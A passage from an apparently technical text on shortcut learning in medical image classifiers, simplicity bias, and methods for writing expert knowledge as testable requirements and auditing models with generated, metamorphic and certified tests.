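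Training at a single hospital wouldn't necessarily remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated emergency department scans from inpatient ones without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

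### COVID-19 in chest radiographs

Early in the pandemic, many developers collected COVID-19 images from one source and images of patients who were healthy or had other illnesses from another. Any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave's 2024 doctoral thesis, includes a study of models trained on such data that DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee released as a preprint in 2020 and published in a journal in 2021.

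The team rebuilt a typical training set from 408 COVID-19 radiographs, many taken from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 NIH radiographs without COVID-19. A second set came from Spanish hospitals, again with separate collections for the two labels. Networks trained on the first set had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from it and 0.76 on the second set. Networks trained on the second set had an AUC of 0.995 on held-out images from it and 0.70 on the first. Nine other network designs showed similar gaps. The gap remained when the team counted only patients whose radiologist had seen signs of the disease. They checked this because some patients with a positive laboratory test have normal-looking lungs, so a difference in labelling could have caused the gap.

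To test one suspected cue, the researchers swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-19-positive image and a negative one. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. The positive image's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99%. Swapping random patches of the same size usually changed the output far less. The marker therefore affected the output, but other features of the positive image also led the model to classify it as positive.

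When the team cropped the images to their central 75% to remove the markers and retrained the networks, external performance did not improve, probably because many other differences between the sources remained. Training on a third set, in which images with both labels came from the same hospitals over the same period, helped more. Those networks scored 0.80 on the outside images, compared with 0.70 for networks trained on the Spanish set, which had about 20 times as many images.

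Even the external scores may have been too high. In both original datasets, men made up a larger share of the COVID-19 patients than of the other patients, and networks could identify a patient's sex from the images from either source. A model that used sex as a cue would still benefit from it when tested on the other dataset, and the test would not expose this shortcut because external tests can expose only shortcuts that stop working on the new data.

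### Medical models in 2025 and 2026

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a broad collection of images and reused for many tasks. These images may come from many hospitals, which should make the model less sensitive to any one hospital, but results so far are mixed.

In pathology, the microscopic study of tissue, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that nine of ten models represented images as similar more because they came from the same medical centre than because they showed the same cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the centre could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy from the representations of all but one of the ten models, and that classification errors could be traced to images from the same centre. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness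 and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training increased the influence of biology relative to that of the centre in every model tested. However, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, cautions that making the scanner harder to predict from a representation does not in itself show clinical robustness.

A well-known suspected shortcut in chest radiographs is the drain that doctors insert to treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. An earlier network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the representations of MedCLIP, a model pretrained on radiographs and medical reports. On the same image collection, the gap was much smaller, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains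 and 0.812 without. This is weak evidence of progress, since they studied only one model, and three of the five images they inspected contained drains that the labels had missed.

A model may also take a shortcut by predicting one disease from signs of another that often accompanies it. *RoentMod* describes a system that edits real radiographs to add a chosen disease. Adding one disease to a radiograph with no findings also raised existing models' scores for other diseases.

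### Why training tends to take the easier cue

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use cues that are easy to compute, even when a harder cue predicts the label just as well. A linear model shows how gradient training can produce such a preference. Let $y$ be $+1$ for melanoma and $-1$ for a benign lesion. Pigment gives a faint signal, $x_1 = y$, and ink a strong one, $x_2 = 3y$. Both predict the label perfectly. The model's output is $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with both weights starting at zero, and the chain rule gives

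$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\,x_i.$$

At every step, the weight on ink therefore moves three times as far as the weight on pigment. The ink signal is also three times as large, so ink contributes nine times as much to the output. If the loss is the squared difference between $f$ and $y$, training ends at $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.3$, where

$$f = 0.1y + 0.9y = y.$$

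The model classifies every held-out example from the same source correctly. If the correlation between ink and diagnosis later reverses, the output becomes $0.1y - 0.9y = -0.8y$, and every diagnosis is wrong. A model that used pigment alone would have fitted the training data equally well, but it would have needed larger weights, and gradient descent started from zero weights finds the smallest weights that fit.

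In a deep network, "easy" has no such exact definition, though the radiograph studies are consistent with the same account. Zech and colleagues found that their network's features varied more with the hospital than with pneumonia. These studies can't show whether a network relied on a cue because it was easy to learn or because it predicted the label well. In the COVID-19 data, for instance, the source matched the label perfectly, so using it would help even a learner with no preference for simple cues. The BERT results also show that the architecture alone doesn't determine which cues a model uses, since changing the seed changed how much a model used gender.

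### When test accuracy does carry over

Models with higher accuracy on the original distribution are often more accurate after a shift too. BiT beat ResNet-50 on standard ImageNet and on all five stress tests in the table above. D'Amour and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models and datasets improved results on shifted images roughly in line with standard accuracy. Their own findings are compatible with this because they compared copies whose standard accuracy was almost identical. Held-out accuracy can help a developer choose between a weak design and a much stronger one, but it is little help in predicting which of two equally accurate models will perform better after a shift.

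Some medical models also transfer well. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, five model configurations trained on one American collection of radiographs lost only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points of AUC when tested on two others. In the 2018 pneumonia study, networks trained on data from a single source did not do significantly worse in Indiana, but Indiana had so few cases that the study could have missed a moderate drop.

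A shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy as long as its correlation with the label holds. In the ink and pigment example, the ink model is more accurate than the pigment model at any clinic where ink agrees with the diagnosis more than 90% of the time. If a model is used only on patients from the same source, with the same equipment and habits, held-out accuracy is a fair estimate of how often it will be right. The estimate becomes unreliable once a new scanner, clinic or patient group changes the correlation between the shortcut and the label.

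A model can also be useless for its purpose even when the correlation it relies on is stable. Zech and colleagues give the chest drain as an example. Doctors insert one after they diagnose a collapsed lung, so drains and diagnoses occur together in every hospital, and a network that detects drains could pass an external test. But in an emergency department, it could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they haven't been treated yet and have no drain.

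## Writing expert knowledge as requirements that can be checked

A requirement is an expert's statement about a model's outputs, or the information behind them, written so that a test can show whether the model meets it. "Ragged borders are suspicious" is too vague to test because it could mean several things for a melanoma classifier, each needing a different test. The model might have to refer every lesion with a ragged border to a doctor, give a lesion a higher score as its border becomes more ragged, or at least encode the border somewhere in its activations.

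### Five kinds of requirement

Let $f(x)$ be the model's estimated probability that the lesion in photograph $x$ is a melanoma. An input-output rule has the form

$$P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x)),$$

where $P$ is a condition on the input and $Q$ a condition on the output. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, take this form from ordinary program verification. For example, $P$ could be an ABCD score above 5.45 and $Q$ a referral. The rule places no demand on lesions that don't meet $P$.

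An invariance requirement names a change $g$ that should not matter, such as rotating the photograph. A trained network rarely gives exactly the same output twice, so the requirement includes a tolerance:

$$|f(gx) - f(x)| \le \varepsilon.$$

Some changes should matter, and the expert knows in which direction. Write $x \preceq_c x'$ if $x'$ shows more of concept $c$ than $x$ and is otherwise the same. The requirement is then

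$$x \preceq_c x' \Rightarrow f(x) \le f(x').$$

Seshia and colleagues use the example of loans, where an applicant with a higher income should not do worse, all else being equal. The melanoma version would be false without "all else being equal", because a smooth nodular melanoma is more dangerous than a ragged benign mole.

An encoding requirement concerns the activations $a^{(l)}$ at layer $l$. It demands that a probe $q$, a small model trained to predict a concept from those activations, be right often enough on new cases:

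$$\Pr\big[q(a^{(l)}(x)) = c(x)\big] \ge \tau.$$

Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, propose a check of this kind, which tests whether a model that labels a picture "truck" also detects "metallic" and "rectangular". A failure matters because later layers cannot use information that a layer has lost, but a model can pass without using the concept, like the toy network that encoded hair but did not use it.

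The remaining kind limits what the model may rely on. Let $h$ be the part of the network after some layer, $a$ the activations there, and $a_{-c}$ the same activations with the information about $c$ removed. For every concept $c$ in a forbidden set $F$,

$$|h(a) - h(a_{-c})| \le \varepsilon.$$

If an auditor can edit the concept in the photograph, as with surgical ink, an invariance test can check the same limit. The activation version is for concepts that can't be edited in the image, such as the clinic where it was taken. Reversing the inequality gives a requirement that the model use a concept. *Brickroutine* (Ziengs, 2022) gives the example of a user who wants to verify that a classifier recognises kitchens by their sinks and ovens.

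Limits on reliance resemble fairness rules, which differ in what they require. Demographic parity requires the same referral rate in every group. A good melanoma model would fail this for age, because older people get more melanomas. A counterfactual rule requires that the decision stay the same when only the protected attribute changes. This avoids the problem with age but is harder to test.

### A requirement sheet for a melanoma classifier

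The sheet below uses an invented clinic and invented thresholds. The clinic takes one dermoscopic photograph of each pigmented lesion and refers the patient if the model's probability $p$ is at least 0.3. The sheet's terms follow the dermoscopic ABCD rule, and three dermatologists score each test lesion.

| Kind | Requirement | Pass threshold | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output rule | A lesion with an ABCD score above 5.45 gets $p \ge 0.3$ | 95% of such lesions | Outputs |
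| Invariance | Rotating or mirroring the photograph changes $p$ by at most 0.02 | 99% of photographs | Outputs, including for altered images |
| Direction of response | Adding a colour, with A, B and D unchanged, lowers $p$ by at most 0.01 | 95% of edited pairs | Outputs, including for altered images |
| Encoded quantity | A probe on the last 64 activations detects whether pigment stops abruptly in four or more border segments | AUC of 0.85 on new patients | Reading activations |
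| Limit on reliance | Removing information about ink, or about the clinic, changes $p$ by at most 0.02 | 95% of photographs, for each | Reading and changing activations |

No finite test can confirm that a formula holds for every $x$, so the requirements use percentages instead. If $n$ independent cases all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the invariance requirement holds for 99% of photographs therefore takes about 300 photographs if none fail, and more if any do.

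A hospital that rents the model through a website and sees only $p$ can check the first three requirements. For the other two, it needs the developer to provide the network or run the tests. To check any requirement except invariance, people must also label or edit pictures.

A useless model could meet every requirement on the sheet. Suppose its 64 activations encode the border well, but the weights after them are all zero, so it returns $p = 0.5$ for every photograph. It refers every high-scoring lesion, and $p$ doesn't change with rotation or ink, or fall when a colour is added. The clinic therefore still needs an accuracy test, including a limit on unnecessary referrals.

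### Why the rules need named properties

McGill and colleagues' network receives a photograph as 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. Nobody can write down which combinations of those numbers represent a ragged border, and if someone could, there would be little need to learn the feature. Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to formally specify a task that imitates human perception.

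Much robustness research avoids this difficulty by requiring the output to stay the same whenever the pixels change by less than some distance $\beta$. Pixel distance is the wrong measure for expert knowledge, because rotating an image by a quarter turn changes nearly every pixel value but not the diagnosis. A blue-grey patch of 20 by 20 pixels covers only 0.8% of the image, yet it can add a colour to the ABCD score.

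Their alternative is a semantic feature space $S$, in which each point $s$ describes a scene in terms that matter to the application. For a self-driving car, $s$ might list the nearby vehicles and pedestrians and the shape of the road. A rendering procedure $R$ turns the description into an image, and similar descriptions should produce similar outputs:

$$s \approx s',\quad R(s) = x,\quad R(s') = x' \ \Rightarrow\ f(x) \approx f(x').$$

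*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the same approach, using a function that measures how similar two abstract items are. A driving simulator can serve as the renderer $R$. Dermatology has no renderer as exact, so auditors have to edit real photographs or ask dermatologists to describe existing ones.

A vocabulary that is too narrow can do harm. If $s$ consists only of the four ABCD scores, the formula requires the network to treat lesions with the same scores alike, so it misses the same differences between them that the hand-designed system missed. The direction and reliance requirements on the sheet are safer because each constrains only how the model responds to one named property.

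Engineers can also state the requirement for the whole system, as *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) recommends. For automatic braking, Seshia and colleagues write that a moving car must always stay more than a distance $\Delta$ from obstacles. Engineers can state this precisely without defining what a pedestrian looks like. A clinic could likewise cap the share of melanomas that go unreferred. But a system-level rule does not determine what the network must do. The constraints that Seshia's group derived from such rules only guide the search for failures.

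### Getting requirements out of experts

People who build these systems rarely receive a complete list of requirements. Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, interviewed four data scientists. One said that a project needs a specified evaluation metric but that customers don't understand the metrics. Another gave an example of how accuracy can mislead, in which 10% of records contain errors and a program that never reports an error is 90% accurate. The interviewees also said that developers must know in advance which attributes a model may not use to discriminate. Those attributes depend on the model's purpose, since using gender may be unlawful in pricing insurance but essential in a medical model.

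For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) held seven group interviews with 19 people at five companies. One participant said it was impossible to specify a self-driving car's behaviour by starting with requirements and breaking them down. Teams instead begin with a rough set, test it in specific driving situations and revise it. Engineers could often work out the accuracy a function needed, but not how precisely people had to label the training images to achieve it. Some clients supplied exact targets that turned out to be impossible to reach with their own data.

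Both samples are small, and Habibullah and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts, but a wider survey had similar results. *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 126 papers and found specification among the most common difficulties, along with explainability and the gap between machine learning engineers and users.

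Mavridou and colleagues propose using language models to draft the formal versions. An engineer types a requirement in plain English, and the model lists its possible readings in a restricted form of English with unambiguous grammar. The software then finds situations where the readings differ, and the engineer accepts or rejects each until one reading remains. Other modules would translate that reading into logic, look for conflicts between requirements and generate tests.

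The same procedure would suit the ragged border. A dermatologist could look at a smooth nodular melanoma beside a ragged benign mole and say whether the mole should score higher. Answering "no" would rule out the reading that compares different lesions and keep the one that changes a single lesion. Dermatologists would probably find this easier than choosing between formulas. But the proposal is an idea paper without an evaluation, so it gives no evidence of how often the language model would omit the reading the expert intended and leave only wrong ones to choose from.

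### Thresholds from human performance

Experts may agree that blur should not change a model's answer but not know how much blur the model should tolerate. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measured how much people tolerate. They applied eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and altered contrast, to photographs with and without cars. About 2,000 online participants saw images for a fifth of a second each and chose "car" or "not car". Five people judged each image, and each kind of change had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images.

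The researchers needed one scale for all eight changes. They used $\Delta_v$, which is 0 for a change that people cannot see or that improves the image, and otherwise 1 minus a standard measure of the visual information that survives. They then located the value $t$ at which human performance fell significantly. With $m$ for accuracy, the requirement on a model is

$$m(f;\ \text{altered images with } \Delta_v \le t)\ \ge\ m(f;\ \text{original images}).$$

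For frost, $t$ was 0.84. A companion requirement compares the model's answers before and after the change, without using correct labels, and its limit for frost was 0.91.

None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the failures differ widely in size. Under added noise, ResNet-50 lost an estimated 0.45 percentage points of accuracy, with a standard error of 0.61. To pass, the estimated loss plus 1.645 standard errors must be zero or less. ResNet-50's total is about 1.5 points, so it fails, although its true loss may be zero. Another network's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. A requirement sheet should therefore give the size of the shortfall beside the verdict, and allow a small tolerance if small losses are harmless.

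The thresholds apply only to the kind of image people were tested on. On a set of low-resolution photographs, the frost threshold fell from 0.84 to 0.61. Setting thresholds for melanoma would require testing dermatologists on dermoscopic images with realistic viewing times.

### Scoring features against expert outlines

Some experts find it easier to point than to write a rule. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2025), in *The FIX Benchmark*, worked with specialists in cosmology, psychology and medicine to measure how well automatically extracted features match the ones experts use. A feature here is a group of pixels, words or time points. For two of the six datasets, the benchmark compares a proposed group $\hat g$ with outlined structures $g^\star$:

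$$\text{ExpertAlign}(\hat g, x) = \max_{g^\star} \frac{|\hat g \cap g^\star|}{|\hat g \cup g^\star|}.$$

If a dermatologist outlines a blue-grey patch of 400 pixels and a method proposes a group of 500 pixels, 300 of them inside the outline, the group's score is $300/600 = 0.5$. Each pixel in the image gets the average score of the groups that cover it, or zero if none do, and the image's FIXScore is the average over all its pixels. Repeating a perfect set of groups therefore cannot raise the score. For the other four datasets, the experts supplied a formula instead of outlines. For example, cosmologists prefer regions of a matter map that are purely dense or purely empty.

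Existing extraction methods had low FIXScores. On gallbladder surgery images, where surgeons had outlined the organs, the best method reached 0.36. Treating the whole image as a single feature scored 0.46, presumably because the outlined regions are large. On chest radiographs, where the outlines came from another trained model rather than from radiologists, the best method reached 0.34. The surgery result shows why a FIXScore pass threshold needs a trivial baseline for comparison. The score also measures whether a group of pixels resembles an expert's feature, not whether the classifier relies on it.

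### When experts disagree

Jin and colleagues chose features that are largely uncontroversial in their fields and left conflicting opinions to later work. That isn't possible for melanoma, because pathologists often disagree about the diagnosis. In *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, published in 2017, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues had 187 American pathologists diagnose skin biopsies and compared their answers with the consensus of an expert panel. The pathologists matched the panel in 92% of readings for the most benign class and 72% for the most advanced melanomas, but in only 25% to 43% for the three classes in between. Most melanoma datasets treat biopsy diagnoses as the correct labels, so the disagreement affects the training labels as well as the requirements.

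Raw agreement can also mislead. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{r - r_0}{1 - r_0}.$$

Here $r$ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and $r_0$ is the share on which they would agree if both answered independently at their usual rates. Suppose two dermatologists agree on whether the border is ragged for 85% of lesions. If each calls half the borders ragged, $r_0$ is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 0.70. If each calls only a tenth of them ragged, $r_0$ is 0.82 and $\kappa$ is 0.17, so their agreement is little better than chance.

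Measuring how often experts agree before setting thresholds prevents impossible demands. If dermatologists match one another on a concept 80% of the time, a probe required to match one of them 95% of the time would have to learn that person's habits. The clinic could apply the input-output rule only to lesions that all three examiners score above 5.45, but this removes the difficult cases, so the sheet should record how many lesions were excluded. Averaging the scores would keep every lesion but hide the disagreement. If the examiners disagree because they use different definitions, they should settle the wording first. The automotive engineers had this problem with lane changes, where annotators could not tell which lane counted as the car's own.

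### When experts are wrong

Agreement among experts doesn't guarantee that a requirement is correct either. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays on a standard scale, and Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. One explanation was that something outside the knee, such as stress, caused the extra pain. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Pierson, Cutler and colleagues trained a network to predict patients' reported pain, rather than the radiologist's grade, from the same kind of X-ray.

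The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education. The researchers concluded that much of the unexplained pain comes from features of the knee that the standard grade leaves out. The network's advantage depended on the diversity of the patients in its training data.

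If auditors had required the network to agree with the radiologists' grade, they would have rejected it because of the information that made it useful. However, the 43% figure does not show what that information is. A network could also narrow the gap by inferring a patient's race from the X-ray, so an auditor would need to rule this out, for instance by checking that the predictions track pain among patients of the same race.

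### Leaving room for information nobody listed

The knee study shows that a limit on reliance can be written as a list of permitted concepts or a list of forbidden ones. A list of permitted concepts would catch shortcuts that nobody anticipated, but it would also rule out discoveries, while a list of forbidden concepts would allow both. A requirement sheet can reduce this problem by including both lists and treating any other concept as unresolved. A model then fails if it relies on a forbidden concept, and auditors investigate if it relies on one that is on neither list.

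*SeFaR* (2026), a method for testing robustness to changes in named features, has a notation that suits expert requirements. It arranges features in trees and uses an underscore for those that nobody has stated. For example, the tree for the vehicle ahead contains its type, its colour and "_". A dermatologist's tree for a lesion could also end with an underscore for unstated features.

Input-output rules that apply in only one direction can leave a model free to use evidence the rules don't cover. The sheet requires referral when the ABCD score is above 5.45, but it doesn't require the model to clear patients with low scores. A model could therefore refer a patient with a low-scoring nodular melanoma, recognised by some property outside the four scores, without breaking any requirement. If the sheet also required low scores to clear the patient, the model would have to repeat the score's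 mistakes.

To decide when to investigate, the auditor could predict the model's output from the listed concepts and record how much of the variation they explain. If the concepts explain 60%, dermatologists would examine the lesions where the prediction and the output differ most. The remaining 40% may understate how much the output depends on unlisted information, because a hidden cue that often accompanies asymmetry would be counted as asymmetry.

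An unlisted cue should be added to the permitted list only if evidence independent of the experts' original rule supports it. The cue should predict later outcomes, such as the spread of the disease, including at clinics with different equipment and practices. It must also be present when the model makes its decision, which rules out the chest drain.

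## Testing outputs on inputs built from a requirement

The input-output rule on the melanoma sheet requires a referral for any lesion with an ABCD score above 5.45. To test it, an auditor needs many photographs of such lesions, but a clinic's archive may hold few. The auditor can instead generate test images from the wording of the requirement.

### From a driving rule to a thousand tests

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for requirements of the form "if … then the network shall …". One example is for a network that controls a simulated car's steering and acceleration from a windscreen camera: if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate.

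The rule comes from a Virginia law against following too closely, but it is deliberately weaker. Ten metres is shorter than any following distance the state's driving manual recommends, and the rule doesn't require braking. A network that breaks the rule therefore also breaks the law, but one that obeys the rule might still follow too closely.

The method has five steps:

1. Split the sentence. The "if" part becomes the precondition, which describes the images to generate. The "shall" part becomes a check on the output, here that acceleration is zero or less.
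2. Write the precondition in terms from a fixed glossary. "Within 10 metres", for example, covers three distance bands: up to 4 metres, 4 to 7, and 7 to 10.
3. Label the training images with these terms. For driving, software turns each simulated scene into a graph of vehicles, lanes and signals, and reads the terms from the connections. For faces and animals, a model that answers questions about pictures says whether each term applies.
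4. Select the training images that meet the precondition and use them to fine-tune an image generator. Mozumder and colleagues used Flux, which turns random noise into a picture that fits a text description. They trained a small set of added weights for each requirement, which took about 80 minutes per driving rule on one graphics processor.
5. Generate 1,000 images, run the network on them and count how many outputs fail the check.

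Fine-tuning matters because the original Flux, given the same description, drew cars driving the wrong way and shifted the camera's viewpoint. For the melanoma rule, the glossary could include "asymmetric across both axes" and "blue-grey present", and the check would be $p \ge 0.3$. Dermatologists would probably have to label the images, since no simulator supplies each lesion's scores.

### What the generated tests found

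Mozumder and colleagues tested 23 requirements on four datasets.

| Dataset | Requirements | Example | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 | A very thick 3 is labelled 3 | About 97% or more for five requirements, lower for one |
| Faces | 6 | A bald person wearing glasses is labelled as wearing glasses | Below 90% for four |
| Simulated driving | 7 | The 10-metre rule | 100% for two, 99.7% for two, below 90% for three |
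| ImageNet animals | 4 | An animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs is labelled as some kind of bird | 93.7–99.5%, across three classifiers |

The 10-metre rule was among the three driving requirements with pass rates below 90%. But a failed test counts against the network only if the image meets the requirement's precondition. Separate classifiers, trained to recognise the glossary terms, classified 91.9% of images across the first three datasets as meeting the precondition, and an average of 82.3% for driving. These classifiers also make mistakes. For the driving requirement with the lowest rate, 65%, most of the rejected images that the researchers inspected appeared to meet the precondition.

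Wherever more than a tenth of the tests failed, the researchers examined 30 of the failures by eye. They report false-positive rates below 11.5%, calculated as a share of all tests, including those that passed. One rule requires the car to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. About 11.3% of its tests failed, but all 30 failures inspected showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate. The reported false-positive rate for this rule is 11.3%, even though every inspected failure was a false alarm.

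The generator had not learned the distance precisely, perhaps because its training images included vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead. After the researchers retrained it without those images, one test in 1,000 failed, and the image in that test also did not meet the precondition.

A failure can also come from the requirement itself. Another rule requires the car to slow down for a red or yellow light, but the network often didn't slow it down. In the failing images the light was far down the road, so the rule probably needed a distance limit. The labels also affect pass rates. When people rather than a model labelled the faces, the same classifier's pass rates fell below 90% for only two of the six face requirements.

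A network may handle one image correctly and fail on a similar one. *SeFaR* tested the same driving network on the 10-metre rule, starting from 100 images that the network had handled correctly. An image editor then changed one property at a time, ten times per image. The network never accelerated when the background changed, but it sometimes did when only the colour of the vehicle ahead changed, especially to blue, green or teal, or when a truck replaced that vehicle.

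### When nobody knows the correct output

Many outputs have no simple right answer to compare with. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by changing the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then comparing the two outputs. For example, an auditor can test the rotation requirement on the melanoma sheet using an undiagnosed lesion, because the probability should be nearly the same before and after rotation, whatever the diagnosis.

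*Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (Peng and Nair, 2026) applied the method to electricity grids. Grid operators need to decide how much each generator should produce to minimize total cost while satisfying physical laws and equipment limits. Solving the equations for this problem is slow, so researchers train neural networks to predict the solution. The input is a file listing the grid's generators, lines and buses, which are the points where equipment connects. Renumbering the buses changes the file but not the grid.

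Let $d$ be the original file, $T$ the change and $P$ the step that puts the outputs back in their original order. A consistent model satisfies

$$P f(T d) = f(d).$$

Suppose a model predicts voltages of 1.02, 0.99 and 1.01 for buses 1, 2 and 3. The auditor reorders the file to list buses 3, 1 and 2, and the model returns 1.01, 1.02 and 0.96. Only the prediction for bus 2 has changed, from 0.99 to 0.96, so the mean difference across the three buses is 0.01. Peng and Nair allowed a mean difference of at most $10^{-6}$ for each kind of output, so this model would fail with a difference 10,000 times the limit.

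They defined 13 such changes and used a conventional solver on a sample of files to check that each change left the problem the same. They left out one combination of grid and change because the solver's costs differed by about seven parts in a billion, which was over their limit.

Each of the 17 model configurations failed at least six of the 13 relations, and at least four even with a tolerance a thousand times looser. Only Microsoft's GridSFM-Open and Argonne National Laboratory's LUMINA-2M were trained. The other 15 configurations had random weights. A single failure by an untrained network proves that its design doesn't guarantee the property, so any consistency would have to come from training.

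To see whether it came from training, Peng and Nair compared each released model with three untrained copies on five grids. The table gives the mean difference on the worst grid for four of the changes, with the range across the untrained copies.

| Change to the file | GridSFM, trained | GridSFM, untrained | LUMINA, trained | LUMINA, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the generators or loads | $3.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-8}$ | up to $1.0 \times 10^{-8}$ |
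| Renumber the buses | 0.279 | 0.010–0.014 | $5.0 \times 10^{-9}$ | up to $3.4 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Reverse a line's stored direction | 0.326 | 0.013–0.037 | 0.299 | 0.005–0.009 |
| Move the reference point for angles | 0.438 | 0.008–0.011 | 0.182 | 0.0002–0.008 |

For each of the 13 changes, the trained and untrained versions were either both within the tolerance or both outside it. Training removed none of the failures and usually made the differences larger, typically by a factor of six or seven. The smaller differences don't show that the untrained networks were better, because their outputs can be nearly constant, which makes them look consistent.

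Most of GridSFM's problem arose before the data reached the prediction network. For one renumbered grid, Peng and Nair replaced the features computed from the file, step by step, with versions that matched the original. The discrepancy barely changed until they replaced the record of which lines form loops, when it fell by a factor of about 580,000. The preprocessing code had built a record that depended on the order of the rows.

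Reordering rows changed the generating cost implied by GridSFM's predictions by a median of 23% of the solver's cost. No operator would have paid that difference, because the predictions already violated the physical constraints.

### Certifying a range of inputs

Generated tests and metamorphic tests both check individual inputs. Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, present AuditAI, a method for proving that a classifier's answer is correct over a whole range of variation, such as every angle of a face up to 30 degrees. With $e_i(x)$ for the angle in image $x$ and $S_i$ for the permitted range, the requirement is

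$$F(x, f(x)) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } e_i(x) \in S_i,$$

where $F$ is positive when the output is unacceptable.

The range contains too many images to test one by one, so AuditAI works in a latent space, where each image is represented by a short list of numbers from which a generator can produce an image. Ideally, one of these numbers controls the angle and nothing else. An encoder converts the photograph into this list, and the classifier computes its score from the same list. The auditor can then let one number vary by up to $\varepsilon$ and calculate how much the score could change.

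A toy classifier shows how the calculation works. Let $z$ be the number that controls the angle, and let a positive score $s$ mean "wearing glasses":

$$s = \max\{0, 1+z\} + \max\{0, 1-z\} - 1.2.$$

If $z$ stays between $-0.3$ and $0.3$, each of the first two terms is at least 0.7. The score is therefore at least $0.7 + 0.7 - 1.2 = 0.2$, which certifies the answer for the whole range. If $z$ can range from $-0.5$ to $0.5$, each term is only guaranteed to be at least 0.5, so the lower bound is $-0.2$ and the proof fails. The classifier is still right, because one term rises as the other falls, keeping the true score at 0.8. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the classifier is wrong. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a refinement with tighter bounds, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

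For a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest radiographs, the researchers could not certify the correct answer for 2% of test images at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, 12% at 1.0 and 43% at 2.0. They also asked online workers to tell real radiographs from generated ones. The workers did little better than guessing up to $\varepsilon = 1.0$ but were right more than 70% of the time at 4.0, so a certificate for the widest range would cover unrealistic images.

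The certificate depends on two assumptions: that the chosen number controls the named property, and that the generator can produce the variation that occurs in practice. A generator trained on images without surgical ink, for example, could not support a certificate about ink. The certificate also does not cover changes outside the latent space. Among 1,000 certified images of towers with altered brightness, Bharadhwaj and colleagues counted 96 as vulnerable to attack through small pixel changes at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. They regard this as a sign of robustness, but the vulnerability would matter where someone might tamper with the images.

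AuditAI also requires the developer to build the classifier around the shared encoder and train it to be certifiable, so an auditor could not apply the method directly to a finished melanoma network.

### What a clean result means

The 3/n limit used for the requirement sheet follows from a short calculation. If a model fails a fraction $p$ of the time, the probability that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

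$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With $n = 300$ tests, a model with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing them all, and a model with a 0.5% failure rate has about a 22% chance. If one test fails, the auditor needs 473 tests in total, instead of about 300, to support the same 1% limit.

The 95% confidence level applies to each requirement separately. With five requirements, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 25%. To keep that chance to at most 5%, the auditor can use 99% confidence for each requirement. This changes the 3 in the formula to 4.6 and raises the number of tests to about 460 per requirement.

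The tests also have to be independent. Ten rotations of each of 30 photographs make 300 tests, but a model that handles one rotation of a lesion well will probably handle the others well. Peng and Nair count the original scenarios and treat the altered versions as repeated measurements. By that standard $n$ is 30, and the bound is about 10%.

The formula also doesn't apply to tests chosen by a search for failures. For example, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) uses a search that repeatedly alters an image's latent code and keeps the versions that bring the classifier closest to a wrong answer. This is a good way to find a fault, but the results are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

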